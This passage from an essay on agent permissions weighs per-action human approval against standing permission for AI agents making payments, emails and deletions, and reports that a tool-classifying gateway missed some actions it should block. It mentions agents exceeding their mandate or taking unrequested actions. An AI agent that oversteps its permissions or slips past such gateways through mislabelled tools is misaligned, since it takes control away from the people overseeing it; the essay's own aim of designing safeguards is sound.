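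Spending limits do not suit every action. A single email could expose the whole customer list, so a limit of ten emails a day would offer little protection. The company could instead let the agent email colleagues freely but require it to ask before emailing a new outside address. It could also let the agent move files to a recoverable folder but require it to ask before erasing them permanently.

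### Does every consequential action need its own consent?

The case for asking every time is that the manager may know something no existing rule or limit covers, such as a supplier dispute that began an hour ago. Separate approval also leaves a clear record of who authorized each payment. Ashurst notes that it is uncertain who bears the loss if an agent exceeds its mandate or misinterprets its instructions. In Yan's study, participants who approved every action also blocked the most unrequested actions.

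Critics reply that asking a person to confirm each action defeats the purpose of having an agent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. If a manager has to confirm each payment, the agent saves the company little work. Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* argues that authentication rules designed for payments by people do not suit agents that make many payments. Resilient Cyber adds that people give many approvals without really reviewing the request, which would make their consent meaningless.

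For matched invoices, the critics have the better case. The manager already consented to the purchase by approving the order, and ordinary code is more reliable than a tired person at checking that the supplier, account and amount match. The ledger must still have a separate entry for each invoice, so that standing permission to pay matched invoices doesn't let the agent pay the same one twice. AP2's open mandates, which let an agent buy within set limits, need the same kind of record.

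There is more reason to ask a person when something is new or the loss could be large, such as a first payment to an account, a change of bank details or a permanent deletion. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its article *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his coding but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

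Standing permission also has to be specific enough for software to check. Freshfields (2026) asks whether payment providers can ensure that an agent's payments follow the payer's instructions. A provider can check a payment against "pay invoices that match an approved order, up to $600 each", but not against "keep our suppliers happy".

The gateway must also identify which tools the rules cover, and it can miss tools that are wrongly labelled. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When a rule banned a given kind of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.
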